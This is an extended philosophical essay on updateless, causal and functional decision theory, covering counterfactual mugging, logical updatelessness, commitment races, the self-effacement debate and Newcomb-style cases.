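Once the agent knows that the coin landed tails, heads has probability zero. Paying is then worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0, so causal and evidential theorists both refuse. The updateless theorist still uses the first calculation, so she pays. Demski and colleagues compare her to a utilitarian whose population consists of her own possible selves. She gives up $100 in the tails world because her self in the heads world gains far more.

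One-boxers in Newcomb's problem at least end up richer than two-boxers. Here, everyone who pays ends up $100 poorer than if she had refused, and knows it when she pays. The policy looks good only if we also count the people whose coin landed heads. A commenter on Nesov's post tried to make paying seem natural with a story about a lottery. While you are out, your neighbor Bob spends $100 of his own money on a ticket for you, with an even chance of winning $10,000. It loses, and he asks for his $100 back. Most people would probably pay him. Other commenters answered that you will see Bob again and want him to keep doing such favors, and that he might have given you the winnings whether or not you would have repaid him for a losing ticket. Without those two features, the intuition that you should pay is much weaker.

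A symmetric version of the game gives a better argument for paying. Whichever way the coin lands, Omega asks the agent for $100, then gives her $10,000 if she would have paid had it landed the other way. An agent who always pays gets $9,900 for certain, and one who never pays gets nothing. But an agent who has seen heads would do even better by paying only on tails, since she would keep her $100 and still get the $10,000. Her two possible selves are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each can spend $100 to give the other $10,000. The argument will persuade people who already think that twins should cooperate in one, but a causal theorist can resist it as she resists the argument about twins.

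### Why she doesn't need to bind herself

Nesov points out that anyone who knew about the game in advance could sign a contract to forfeit $1,000 if she refused to pay. A causal theorist would pay up to $4,950 for the contract before Omega examined her, and up to $100 to get out of it after seeing tails. The table shows what the successors of causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT) would do, depending on when the agent switched.

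| When the agent switches | CDT's successor | EDT's successor | UDT, with no switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before Omega examines her | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| After the examination, before she learns how the coin landed | Refuses | Pays | Pays |
| After she learns that it landed tails | Refuses | Refuses | Pays |

An operation that would force the updateless theorist to pay is worth nothing to her, because she was going to pay anyway. Now suppose that after she has seen tails, someone offers her a free operation that would let her keep the money. She turns it down. Accepting it on tails would be part of her policy, and Omega would have foreseen it, so a policy that includes the operation is worth $0 to her, while her present one is worth $4,950. Seeing the coin changed her beliefs about how it landed, but not the figures by which she ranks policies. Her ranking therefore never drifts in the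 way that gives causal and evidential theorists a reason to rebind themselves.

Her choice still depends on what she believed at the start. A commenter on Nesov's post invented No-mega, a being that gives $10,000 to anyone who would *not* have paid Omega. Let *p* be her prior probability that her visitor will be No-mega, with Omega as the only alternative. Paying is then worth $4,950 × (1 − *p*) and refusing $10,000 × *p*, so she should refuse if *p* is above about 0.33, even when she can see that her visitor is Omega. She doesn't need a new decision theory to deal with No-mega, since UDT already tells her to refuse when *p* is that high. But if her prior was badly wrong, nothing she sees later will correct the weights she uses.

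### Using a digit of pi as the coin

Omega could use a mathematical fact instead of a coin. Suppose it asks for $100 if the trillionth digit of pi is even, and if the digit is odd, it pays $10,000 to anyone who would have paid the $100 had the digit been even. To show that it didn't pick a digit it already knew to be even, Omega can ask the agent for a random number before describing the game and use the digit at that position. An agent who hasn't calculated the digit thinks it is equally likely to be even or odd, so a policy of paying is again worth $4,950 to her.

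UDT as defined so far doesn't specify what she should do next. She is supposed to ignore her observations when ranking policies, but she can learn the digit without observing it. If she is powerful enough, she may calculate it while working out which policy is best. She would then find that the digit is even, that "odd" was never possible, and that paying would lose her $100. To keep paying, she has to choose her policy as if she didn't know the digit, even though it follows from the definition of pi. Researchers call this logical updatelessness.

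When the digit is odd, Omega also has to work out what she would have done if it had been even, a logically impossible case. Suppose it runs a simulation of her and tells the simulation that the digit is even. A participant in an online discussion of the problem thought that an agent who checks the digit could then win either way. If the digit really is even, she refuses and keeps her $100. If it is odd, her simulated self does the calculation, notices that Omega's statement is false, and agrees to pay, which costs her nothing and earns her the $10,000. Another participant replied that Omega asks what she would do if the calculation itself had come out even, not what she would do on hearing a false statement, so checking wouldn't reveal anything. The reply works only if we can make sense of a calculation coming out differently, and Yudkowsky and Soares admit that functional decision theory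 (FDT) has a gap here.

An agent who ignored the digit altogether would also lose something, since knowing it might help her elsewhere. If she could foresee that it would be useful only for answering a quiz show host, she could plan to use it there and disregard it when Omega calls. But she usually can't foresee where a piece of mathematics will be useful.

### The program a smaller agent would choose

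Scott Garrabrant proposed making an agent logically updateless by limiting how much calculation goes into choosing its policy. The agent can't be ignorant of every calculation, because it is itself a calculation, but anything too hard to work out within the limit counts as something it will observe later. The policy specifies how to act for each possible result of those harder calculations.

Such a policy amounts to a computer program. A program can carry out the hard calculations itself and then give the response that the policy assigns to the results, and any program the agent might run corresponds to a policy. So in Garrabrant's proposal, an agent with very little computing power chooses which program to run once it has more:

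$$m_t=\underset{m\in M}{\mathrm{argmax}}\;E_t(u \mid \text{my later self runs } m)$$

*M* is the set of programs the agent could choose, *u* is utility, and *E*ₜ is expected value as the agent estimates it after *t* steps of calculation. If *t* is too small for the agent to have reached the trillionth digit of pi, it assigns a value of $4,950 to a program that pays Omega and $0 to a program that first calculates the digit and then pays only if that is profitable. It therefore picks the first program, and will pay even if it later knows the digit.

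Garrabrant then observes that any agent that can rewrite itself and gains computing power over time is already in this position. The program that the early agent picks for its later self is called the "son" of that agent. He concludes that, where computing power accumulates, being logically updateless is the same as being the son of a limited agent. The formula has the early agent reason evidentially, which Garrabrant says is how people usually understand UDT, but he regards this as optional. Each decision theory *X* has a logically updateless version, which is son-of-*X*.

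If he is right, a logically updateless agent is itself a successor, chosen at the start by a much weaker agent, so UDT isn't quite an alternative to having a successor. The choice is good only if the weaker agent's way of choosing was good. An early agent that followed CDT would pick a program that was updateless about digits the agent hadn't yet calculated but still defected against an old twin.

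Garrabrant was dissatisfied with any explanation that relies on son-of-*X*, the agent that *X* would turn into. He considers such agents opaque, because one has to work out what the new agent is before asking what it would do, and one usually understands it much less well than *X*. He also considers them unmotivated, because important ideas get short names, and a person with a good reason to like son-of-*X* would probably call it something else.

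Paul Christiano replied that if we trust *X*'s decisions, we should trust its decision to replace itself, and if we don't, we are in trouble whatever it turns into. In his view, people who build an agent don't need a separate theory of its successor, just as they don't need one for each of its other decisions. He agreed that this leaves son-of-*X* unsatisfying to think about, and that using a worse decision theory for a while would do some harm, but he couldn't see why that should make *X* a bad thing to build.

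His reply is sound for anyone who trusts *X* completely. Someone who trusts CDT about everything should accept its refusal to install the patch against a blackmailer who has the original code. But a designer might rely on a causal agent to invest money or fly a plane and still think it mistaken about twins and old predictions, and that mistake would affect its choice of successor more than it affects most of its other decisions. The opacity matters to her because she has to find out which of its decisions the mistake affects.

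### How long to think first

Wei Dai, who had proposed a similar scheme called UDT2 in 2011, doubted that there is a good answer to how much calculation the early agent should do. If it does too little, its probabilities for mathematical statements are mostly noise and it may choose a terrible policy, but if it does too much, it learns facts that reduce its bargaining power.

The first danger is that the agent will pay for possibilities it has since ruled out. Suppose it fixes its policy so early that it still gives 91 a 10% chance of being prime. Omega later tells it that 91 isn't prime, asks for $100, and says that if 91 had been prime, it would have paid the agent $10,000, provided the agent would pay now. By the agent's early estimate, paying is worth 0.1 × $10,000 − 0.9 × $100 = $910, so it pays, even though it knows by then that 91 is 7 × 13. At these stakes, it would pay over any false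 claim to which it once gave more than about a 1% chance. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski 2024) considers a mugger who repeats the game using the same coin flip each time. If the mugger about 91 came back every day for a year, the agent would hand over $36,500.

The second danger comes from other agents. In the game of Chicken, each of two players can yield or be aggressive, and if both are aggressive they have a ruinous fight. The payoffs to one player might be:

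| | Other yields | Other is aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | 2 | 1 |
| Be aggressive | 3 | −10 |

A player who waits to see what the other does and then makes her best response never gets into a fight. But if the other player knows this about her, he will be aggressive, and she will get 1 while he gets 3. She would rather commit to aggression before she finds out anything about him. If she thinks he will yield with probability *y*, she expects 13*y* − 10 from aggression and 1 + *y* from yielding, so she commits if *y* is above about 0.92. If both players start out 95% sure that the other will yield, each expects 2.35 from aggression and 1.95 from yielding, so both commit and both get −10.

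People who work on these problems call this a commitment race. Learning what the other player has done can weaken her position, and so can reasoning about him. She might conclude that he is bound to be aggressive, and then wish she had committed before thinking about it. Dai feared that when several groups build AI systems, each will have an incentive to give its own system less time to think than would otherwise be best, so that the system commits early enough for others to take its commitments as given, rather than having to take theirs as given.

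Garrabrant didn't claim to have an answer. He planned to leave the amount of initial calculation as an adjustable number. He would then look for proofs that an agent does well if the number is high enough, at least on problems that arise late enough. Such proofs would describe what a solution achieves, but not how to choose the number.

### Soto's trade-off and Yudkowsky's reply

Soto, who worked with Demski on logical updatelessness, published two posts in February 2024 that turn these difficulties into a general argument. He treats building a son as committing to a policy for the whole future. An agent that ranks policies by expected value can be sure it will never want a son different from itself only if it keeps using its present probabilities forever. Complete updatelessness is therefore the only stable arrangement, and it locks in whatever the agent believed when it stopped revising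 its prior. Because there is always more to learn, no agent can ever safely lock in its beliefs.

This claim is too strong if it covers every set of problems. A causal theorist who never expects to meet a predictor or a copy of herself has no reason to replace her rule, and she updates on everything. The claim is plausible for agents that must be stable whatever problems they face. It also fits son-of-CDT, which is completely updateless about anything it learns after the switch.

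According to Soto, the agent can't escape the problem by learning everything and then deciding what to use. If that decision depends on what she has learned, other people can exploit the dependence, and if it doesn't, she is still being updateless. At best, she can guess in advance which facts are safe to act on. He doubts that very capable AI systems would all guess alike, which was the hope he was criticizing.

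Yudkowsky replied that he didn't recognize updatelessness in this picture of agents who are afraid to learn. An updateless agent reacts to each new fact as its past self would have wanted, so learning can't put it in conflict with its past self or its counterfactual selves, and it "should never need to remain ignorant of anything". It could regret learning a fact only if someone punished it for doing so, and he thought the punisher should end up worse off for it.

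Soto agreed that updateless agents learn and admitted that he had exaggerated their fear of information. He was concerned about whether an agent lets its *actions* depend on a fact, and no rule settles that for every prior. One updateless agent may judge it best to respond to an opponent's commitments, while another may judge it best to ignore them. If their priors differ in the wrong way, they end up in a fight that both wanted to avoid, even though each followed the policy that looked best under its own prior. He had seen no convincing argument that powerful agents would start with compatible priors.

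Yudkowsky is right about most everyday learning. "Look at the map, then take the shorter road" is a policy, and it beats any policy of ignoring the map, so an updateless driver consults the map like everyone else. But his reply doesn't help the agent who gave 91 a 10% chance of being prime. She has since learned that it isn't prime, and she pays because her past self wanted her to.

Another participant proposed a way out of the races. In Chicken, a player could first offer to toss a coin to decide who yields, which is worth 2 to each of them. If the other player has already committed to aggression, she should be aggressive often enough to make him regret it. With the payoffs above, if she is aggressive with probability *s*, his expected payoff is 3 − 13*s*, which falls below 2 once *s* exceeds 1/13. At just over that probability, her own expected payoff is about 0.15, compared with 1 if she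 always yielded. Soto answered that the opponent might have committed to punishing anyone whose idea of fairness differs from his own, so the proposal works only against the kind of opponent she expected. He accepted that it might do well in practice.

### Agents that are only partly updateless

Complete updatelessness and updating on everything are the two ends of a range. Soto describes an agent's options as sets of facts that it commits not to act on. With three facts there are eight such sets, from the empty one to all three. Many of them can't be ranked by how updateless they are, such as one that ignores the first fact but uses the second and one that does the reverse. He thinks a good model of real agents has a small, slow part that recommends policies and a large, fast part that carries them out. The slow part might recommend for years that the agent pay Omega, and then stop. Such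 an agent collects much of what a committed agent would, but it isn't fully stable.

In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin consider a limited agent who may never have thought of a possibility, which is different from thinking it unlikely. When she does think of it, she works out what prior she should have had if she had been aware of it from the start, and reassesses her commitments using that prior. She still doesn't update on how the coin landed. Suppose she had always paid Omega and had never imagined No-mega. Once she thinks of No-mega, she asks how likely it should have seemed at the beginning. She stops paying if the answer is 40%, but continues if it is 5%.

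*Open-minded updatelessness* reports that each of the proposal's two versions has one of two desirable properties but does not always have the other. The paper favors the version that is best by the revised prior, although other agents can sometimes exploit it. It assumes a theory of which prior goes with which state of awareness. In the discussion of the paper, its authors defend judging commitments by the prior the agent should have had, whereas a stricter approach would keep to the view of her less aware self. A critic objected that the races would continue as long as agents can influence what occurs to one another. For instance, a blackmailer could draw his victim's attention to only the possibilities that make giving in look wise.

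Demski has since argued, in *Coherent Care*, that the need for a prior is "a real cost" of UDT. CDT and EDT can advise an agent given her present beliefs, preferences and options (CDT also needs her causal beliefs). UDT also needs the beliefs she started from, which a description of her situation doesn't contain. For any problem in which the agent's beliefs match what really happens to agents like her, there is a prior with which UDT does as well as possible, but no single prior achieves this in all such problems. If we count the prior as part of the agent's present state of mind, it can change along with the rest of her, which gives a kind of open-minded updatelessness.

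He also sketches a way to decide how updateless an agent should be, though he says he hasn't fully worked it out. An agent may be unsure what she cares about, and some facts are relevant to that. If she cares only about money in the real world, she learns which world to care about from how Omega's coin landed, and she may refuse to pay. An agent who treats every fact this way updates on everything, while one with no such uncertainty is completely updateless. On this view, two people can disagree about paying Omega without either being irrational, because they want different things.

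Existing proofs don't yet cover these proposals. Demski's *Seeking Collaborators* mentions only one limited result for agents who haven't worked out all the consequences of their beliefs. *Tiling Without Omniscience* tries to extend the theorems of Demski and colleagues to agents who learn from repeated decisions. It argues that, under certain conditions, any advantage such an agent sees in modifying itself shrinks to zero on average over time. One condition is that the agent comes to estimate the value of its options correctly, but an agent that freezes its early beliefs can't ensure this.

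### An arbitrary prior and an arbitrary date

Every agent who reasons with probabilities, including one who follows UDT, has to start from some prior. If the agent updates, a bad prior matters less as evidence comes in. A causal theorist who once gave 91 a 10% chance of being prime loses nothing by it after she has done the division. An updateless agent can correct the same belief, but the old estimate still lowers her payoff wherever someone has tied a reward to what she would do if 91 were prime. She has to accept these losses in order never to want to switch theories, and their size depends on how good her first beliefs were and how often people offer such rewards.

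UDT removes son-of-CDT's dependence on the date of the switch. Two updateless twins with the same prior cooperate regardless of when they were copied. But two updateless agents can want the same things, know the same mathematics today and still disagree about paying Omega, because one fixed her policy before calculating the digit of pi and the other fixed hers ten minutes later, after calculating it. They are in much the same position as the two sisters who switched a year apart. If Garrabrant's identification is correct, the cases are similar because a stage of calculation is also a kind of date.

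A causal theorist can explain why the date of her switch matters, at least on the day itself, by pointing to what the switch will and won't affect. An updateless theorist has to argue instead that her prior was a reasonable place to start, and there is still no settled account of which mathematical truths a reasonable prior should already include. However, she loses nothing by starting from that prior, by the standard she uses to choose, while a follower of son-of-CDT can compare herself with an updateless twin and see how much more she would have gained by switching earlier. Moving either the date or the prior earlier lets the agent's policy affect more of the world's predictions and copies, but she has to choose that policy while knowing less.

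## Whether recommending a replacement counts against a theory

A causal decision theorist who expects to meet predictors wants to replace her theory, but an updateless theorist never does. Many critics think this is a reason to believe that causal decision theory (CDT) is false. But CDT is a claim about which decisions are rational, and it could be true even if people might do better by running some other procedure. The critics therefore need another premise to show that recommending a replacement is evidence against a theory.

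### The argument and its missing premise

In the 2019 discussion under Shlegeris's post, the participant who leaned towards CDT set out the critics' argument in steps:

1. Over their lifetimes, agents who use CDT as their decision procedure get less expected utility than agents who use certain other procedures.
2. Agents should use whichever procedure will get them the most expected utility over their lifetimes.
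3. So agents should not use CDT as their decision procedure.
4. If agents should not use a procedure, the matching criterion of rightness is false.
5. So CDT, as a criterion of rightness, is false.

A causal theorist who expects enough predictors to examine her in the future can accept everything up to step 3 while still measuring expected utility causally. The argument therefore depends on step 4, which the participant called No Self-Effacement.

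Without restrictions, No Self-Effacement is too strong. A predictor who rewards people for choosing alphabetically would give followers of almost any theory a reason to switch, so the principle would refute all those theories. It would also refute expected utility theory because someone with half a second to dodge a car shouldn't stop to calculate. Its defenders have to limit it to fair problems and to agents who can deliberate without using time or effort, and the two sides already disagree about which problems are fair.

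No Self-Effacement also conflicts with Don't Make Things Worse. Suppose that Don't Make Things Worse is true, and that "worse" means worse than what the agent could have caused instead. Then the correct criterion forbids an agent who can see $1,000,000 in the transparent box B from leaving the other $1,000 behind. Now suppose that a perfect predictor will examine her tomorrow and fill box B only if she would take it alone. If she keeps a procedure that matches the correct criterion, she is certain to end up $999,000 worse off than if she becomes a one-boxer, so by Don't Make Things Worse she should not keep it. No Self-Effacement then implies that the correct criterion is false, which is a contradiction.

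The proof relies on the causal meaning of "worse". A functional decision theorist doesn't think one-boxing makes things worse, so she can keep both principles in this case, while a causal theorist has to choose between them.

This conflict weakens the charge that son-of-CDT is the worst of both worlds, which rests partly on the fact that son-of-CDT sometimes violates Don't Make Things Worse. To conclude from this that CDT is false, a critic would also have to assume that a rational choice of procedure never leads to irrational acts. But that assumption is another form of No Self-Effacement, so the critic can't combine it with Don't Make Things Worse.

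The participant who leaned towards CDT granted that self-effacement is some evidence against a theory, but thought it weaker evidence than violating Don't Make Things Worse. They based this ranking only on intuition. Another participant compared the situation to Arrow's theorem, which proves that no voting system can meet a certain list of attractive conditions, and suggested that there may be no single correct criterion of rightness. The first participant agreed this was possible.

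### Theories that advise people to act irrationally

Moral philosophers are used to theories that imply people should not follow them. Parfit (1984) begins *Reasons and Persons* by asking what self-defeat shows about a theory. He answers that in some cases it shows nothing, while in others we must extend, revise or reject the theory. He starts with the Self-interest Theory, according to which each person should aim at whatever would make her own life go best. He argues that this theory can be indirectly self-defeating without failing in its own terms, then makes the same argument about consequentialism.

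Schelling's Case, from Parfit's *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001), shows how this can happen. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man unlocks his safe. Giving in might not save them, because the robber may kill the whole family to avoid being caught. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane. The robber can now see that threats are useless and that the man is in no state to call the police. While the drug lasts, the man beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. It was rational for the man to take the drug, even though it made him do irrational things such as burning the manuscripts.

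Parfit adds that if people can change their dispositions, nobody can always act rationally by the standards of the Self-interest Theory. They act irrationally either by failing to acquire the most useful disposition or, if they do acquire it, by what they do later. A causal theorist with a week's notice of Newcomb's problem is in the same position. By her own standards, she must make a mistake either today or when she reaches the boxes, and the mistake at the boxes costs her much less money.

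Utilitarians advise people against always calculating utility, partly because it takes time and partly because others distrust anyone who thinks that way. Few philosophers think this refutes utilitarianism, so it is unclear why recommending a replacement should refute CDT.

The comparison with utilitarianism is closest when the problem is other people's distrust, because they respond to a disposition, as Newcomb's predictor does. It is less close when the problem is the time that calculating takes. A utilitarian who follows rules of thumb to save time can still go back to her criterion when the stakes are high and she has time to think. A causal theorist can't keep the option of going back to CDT, because if she would use it when facing the boxes, she would take both, and the predictor would foresee that. She has to give up CDT more completely than a utilitarian usually gives up calculating.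 But the man who takes the drug also completely gives up his ordinary way of deciding until it wears off, and that doesn't seem to count against the theory that recommended taking it.

### Gauthier's attempt to close the gap

The philosopher David Gauthier tried to develop a theory on which it is rational to act on any disposition that it is rational to have. He was interested in promises that benefit everyone if everyone keeps them, but that each person would gain by secretly breaking. He thought people are "translucent", meaning that others can often tell what they intend. Others therefore won't make agreements with someone who plans to break her promises, and she would do better to become trustworthy. As Darwall (2022) describes the argument, Gauthier concludes that people should accept a theory he calls constrained maximization, which tells them to keep mutually beneficial agreements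 in Prisoner's Dilemmas and otherwise to maximise their own utility. He then argues that because people should accept this theory, it is also correct.

On this view, an act is rational if it carries out a disposition or plan that it was rational to adopt. One-boxing would then be rational for anyone who had good causal reasons to become a one-boxer, and No Self-Effacement would be true almost by definition. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz says that functional decision theory (FDT) closely resembles Gauthier's proposal, which Yudkowsky and Soares don't mention in the draft he reviewed.

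Gauthier at first held that it is rational to act on a disposition if you acquired it in the reasonable belief that it would make your life go better. Parfit objects with a story about two people on a desert island, each of whom can read the other's intentions. One has a bomb and keeps threatening to explode it, hoping to make the other his slave. The victim's only defence is to become someone who ignores threats, and he succeeds. Then, in a momentary lapse, the bomber threatens to blow them both up unless the victim hands over a coconut. On Gauthier's view, the victim should keep his coconut, knowing that this will kill him, and Gauthier once accepted that conclusion.

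Gauthier later added the condition that the person must still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition made his life go better. Because the victim might seem to lose this reason when he hears the threat, Parfit changes the story so that ignoring threats has already saved the victim's life once, and a rescue party has just landed on the beach and would free him within minutes. Acquiring the disposition did make his life go better, so according to the revised view he should still die rather than give up the coconut.

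Gauthier could avoid this by requiring that the disposition benefit the person at the time he acts. The victim could then rationally hand over the coconut, but people could also rationally break promises, because being trustworthy often benefits them only while they are negotiating. The same problem arises for one-boxing. By causal standards, a one-boxing disposition is useful until the predictor has finished examining the agent, and after that it costs her $1,000. If only present benefits count, she should take both boxes. To call her one-boxing rational on Gauthier's grounds, we have to count past benefits too, which seems to imply that the victim should die rather than give up his coconut.

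Someone might reply that the victim can't help himself, because his disposition is too strong. Parfit thinks this might excuse him from some kinds of criticism but wouldn't make his act rational. If nothing stops a person except her own desires and dispositions, in the relevant sense she could have done otherwise. A causal theorist can say the same about a one-boxer who feels unable to reach for the second box.

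Schelling's Case is a further problem for Gauthier. Gauthier replied that the man's crazy acts are useful because they convince the robber that the man is immune to threats. Parfit therefore supposes that the robber saw the man take the drug and already knows what it does. The crazy acts now do only harm, but they come from an advantageous disposition, so Gauthier has to call them rational. A functional theorist has a better reply, because she evaluates the output of the agent's decision function, and a man driven mad by a drug is arguably no longer running that function.

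### A useful belief and a true one

Gauthier also argued that people who accept his view do better than people who accept the Self-interest Theory. Parfit doubts this, because the Self-interest Theory also advises people to acquire the useful dispositions. The two theories differ over whether it is rational to act on those dispositions afterwards. Believing Gauthier's view would help only if people found it hard to become disposed to do things they consider irrational. Gauthier argued that this was true of nuclear deterrence, since nobody could form the intention to retaliate while believing that retaliation would be irrational.

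The FDT advocate in the 2019 discussion suggested something similar about CDT. A person who identifies with CDT and praises it may find it harder to go through with one-boxing, even after deciding she should become a one-boxer. This is plausible for people, though not for a program that can rewrite its own code.

A useful belief isn't necessarily true. Parfit credits Shelly Kagan with an objection to the first version of Gauthier's argument, which used the Self-interest Theory to recommend believing Gauthier's view. If the Self-interest Theory is true, Gauthier's view is false, because the two are incompatible. If the Self-interest Theory is false, its recommendations don't matter. Either way, its recommendation is no evidence for Gauthier's view. When Gauthier later dropped the Self-interest Theory as a premise, Parfit answered that Gauthier was confusing practical reasons for having a belief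 with evidence that it is true.

Kagan's objection works equally well against anyone who argues that son-of-CDT is the correct theory of rational choice because CDT recommends it. It also explains why CDT doesn't contradict itself. CDT implies that adopting another rule would be beneficial, but not that the other rule is right about which acts are rational. A critic again needs something like No Self-Effacement to get from the first claim to the second.

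### Whether payoffs provide a neutral test

The FDT advocate thought the case against CDT didn't need that principle, because son-of-CDT gets less utility than FDT. Since each theory calculates expected utility in its own way, the advocate wanted to compare what people actually win, on average. The participant who leaned towards CDT replied that son-of-CDT has the highest expected payoff by causal standards, and that a critic who calculates expectations in another way is assuming that CDT is false.

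Actual winnings look more neutral than expectations, but we still have to decide which people to compare. Suppose 1,000 one-boxers and 1,000 two-boxers face Newcomb's problem, and the predictor correctly predicts the choices of 99% of each group.

| | One-boxers | Average winnings | Two-boxers | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box B is full | 990 | $1,000,000 | 10 | $1,001,000 |
| Box B is empty | 10 | $0 | 990 | $1,000 |
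| Everyone | 1,000 | $990,000 | 1,000 | $11,000 |

One-boxers win far more overall, but two-boxers win $1,000 more both among people with a full box and among people with an empty one. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. Both sides use actual averages, but the advocate of FDT compares everyone, while a causal theorist compares people whose boxes had the same contents, because an agent can't choose what is in her box.

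A randomised experiment wouldn't settle the matter either. If an experimenter assigns people to one-boxing or two-boxing before the predictor examines them, the one-boxers will average $979,000 more. If the assignment comes after the predictor has filled the boxes, the two-boxers will average $1,000 more. The Prisoner's Dilemma with twins is similar. If the experimenter assigns the same rule to both twins in each pair, cooperators get 2 each and defectors get 1. If the experimenter tosses a coin separately for each twin, cooperators average 1 and defectors average 2. Causal and functional theorists agree about all these results but disagree about which experiment an agent should have in mind when she meets a twin that already exists.

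Advocates of FDT don't always judge a choice by how well the people who make it do on average. In the smoking lesion problem, people who abstain live longer on average than people who smoke, because few of them have the lesion. Yet FDT recommends smoking, because the lesion doesn't depend on anyone's decision function. Evidential theorists could complain that FDT's followers end up worse off. FDT's advocates may be right about smoking, but they are relying on their own account of what depends on a decision.

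In reply to a comment on *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz proposes asking instead which theory gives better results over a wide range of decision problems, however people came to face them. He thinks selfish causal theorists generally do better by that test than selfish followers of FDT. He admits he can't prove that his test is the right one.

*Riches and Rationality* (Gallow 2021) presents the dispute as a dialogue between Erica, who takes one box, and Chloe, who takes two. When Erica asks why Chloe isn't rich, Chloe complains that Erica was offered more money. She then reminds Erica of an earlier game with transparent boxes. Both women had found the box that could hold $1,000,000 empty, while a third player, Fred, had found it full and taken only that box. Chloe thinks Fred was surely wrong to leave the rest of the money. If Erica is an evidential theorist, she has to agree, since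 she too would have taken everything she could see. But Fred went home richer than either of them, so Erica can't treat being rich as proof of being rational, though Fred could if he followed FDT.

Chloe eventually decides that rational people are those who *create* the most wealth in the long run, and she adopts a new version of causal theory to match. On a simple version of this measure, the wealth an agent creates is what she gets minus what she would have had if she had chosen differently. Each two-boxer then creates $1,000 and each one-boxer destroys $1,000, however much they take home. This measure captures what a causal theorist cares about, but it is no more neutral than the advocate's average, because "would have had" holds the contents of the box fixed.

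Arbital suggests a different standard, based on accuracy. Suppose two thirds of people take one box, and a causal theorist who doesn't yet know what she will do therefore thinks that B is full with probability 2/3. She values taking both boxes at about $667,667, takes both, and nearly always gets $1,000, so her estimate for the act she chose was badly wrong. A causal theorist can fix this by treating her own inclination as evidence. If she expects to take both boxes and the predictor is 99% accurate, she values taking both at $11,000, which is correct, and taking B alone at $10,000, so she still takes both. Arbital objects that in other problems, agents who keep revising in this way can keep switching between options without settling, but in Newcomb's problem accuracy doesn't favor either side.

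### Rachel and Irene

The causal theorist James Joyce gave the best-known reply to the question about riches. In his version of Newcomb's problem, a psychologist predicted on Friday whether you would accept $1,000 if offered it on Monday. If he expected you to refuse, he put $1,000,000 in your bank account. Irene refuses and is rich, while Rachel accepts and is not.

Rachel explains that she was never going to get more than $1,000. She knew she was the type who takes the money, and that the psychologist knew it too, so she could reasonably assume her account was empty. She admits she wishes she were the type who refuses it, but in Joyce's words she "is wishing for Irene's options, not sanctioning her choice".

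Barnett's *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action* restates Joyce's point algebraically. If *N* is the amount the psychologist has already put in the account, then on Monday the agent is choosing between *N* and *N* + $1,000. Comparing $1,000,000 with $1,000 treats *N* as still open, but the agent believes it is already fixed.

Arbital replies that Rachel takes the money only because she thinks she is powerless over her type. On Monday, her algorithm is computing whether she is the type who refuses, and she controls the answer in the same sense that she controls her hand. In a deterministic world, she already has some such control over facts about the past. In Gary Drescher's example, raising your hand today settles whether the universe a billion years ago was in a state that would lead to your raising it.

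In the 2019 discussion, the FDT advocate added that someone who feels free to change her mind at the last minute is imagining herself outside the chain of causes that the psychologist studied. The participant who leaned towards CDT answered that determinism raises the same difficulty for every theory. If the past fixes what Rachel will do on Monday, it also fixes which decision rule people will adopt or build into a machine, yet everyone talks about what would happen if they chose a different rule. Determinism therefore doesn't show that Rachel should refuse the money. She can agree that her act reveals her type and still deny that she should treat her type as something she chooses.

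Barnett accepts Joyce's reply to the argument from riches but thinks Rachel should refuse the money anyway. He argues that she knows the prediction reliably tracks her choice, and that this matters to her decision even though her act doesn't cause the prediction. On his view, the case for one-boxing has to rest on what an agent should take into account on Monday, and comparing bank balances can't establish that.

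Rachel can still act on part of her wish. By her own causal reasoning, she should take the $1,000 now and become someone who refuses offers from anyone who hasn't yet made a prediction about her. From then on, she will turn down those offers as Irene does, while thinking each refusal is a mistake.

### Why not adopt UDT outright?

The FDT advocate asked why a causal theorist in Rachel's position should stop there instead of fully adopting updateless decision theory (UDT) and getting a simpler theory as well.

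An agent who follows only CDT has no reason to switch to UDT, because by CDT's causal standard UDT loses her $1,000 each time she faces a prediction made before she switched. She values simplicity only if it causes something she wants. If she expected a clever friend to talk her into UDT, she would count this as a loss and might pay to avoid the conversation. For the same reason, she can't consistently believe CDT and think it rational for her to adopt FDT, unless FDT is the rule with the best causal results.

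The advocate's question makes more sense if we ask it of someone who *believes* CDT because she finds the arguments for it convincing. Such a person can choose a successor, as Rachel does, by taking CDT for granted and asking which successor would have the best results. She can also change her mind about whether CDT is true, and the twins, the blackmailer and CDT's failure to endorse itself may all count as evidence. If they persuade her that CDT is false, she has no reason to make an exception for old predictions. She will cooperate with a twin made last year, which son-of-CDT does only if cooperating would cause the twin to cooperate.

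Many people are unsure which theory is true. According to Arbital, Nozick once suggested averaging evidential and causal expected utilities, so that a large gain by one measure can outweigh a small loss by the other. Someone who is torn between CDT and FDT could do the same, weighting each theory by how confident she is in it. If *c* is her confidence in FDT and she has no confidence in any third theory, she should take FDT's advice when

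$$c \times (\text{gain according to FDT}) > (1-c)\times(\text{loss according to CDT})$$

| Case | Gain according to FDT | Loss according to CDT | Confidence in FDT needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxing after a 99% accurate prediction | $979,000 | $1,000 | About 0.1% |
| Cooperating with an identical twin made last year | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Taking a visible bomb, if she values her life at $10 million | About $100 | About $10 million | About 99.999% |

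A person who gives FDT a 10% chance of being true would therefore take one box, even though she still thinks CDT is probably true, but she would defect against the twin and leave the bomb alone. Her choices match neither UDT's nor son-of-CDT's. The method is open to dispute because it assumes we can weigh a gain by one theory's standard against a loss by another's. If she acted on whichever theory she found more likely, she would take both boxes until her confidence in FDT passed 50%.

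Her uncertainty also gives her a reason to be careful about switching. If she irreversibly adopts son-of-CDT today and an argument for FDT convinces her next year, she will go on defecting against old twins after she has stopped believing that she should. Waiting is also risky, because a predictor might examine her in the meantime. But causal, evidential, functional and updateless theorists all agree that she should become a one-boxer for predictors who haven't examined her yet. She can bind herself to that now, and handle old predictions and old twins according to whichever theory she believes when she meets them.
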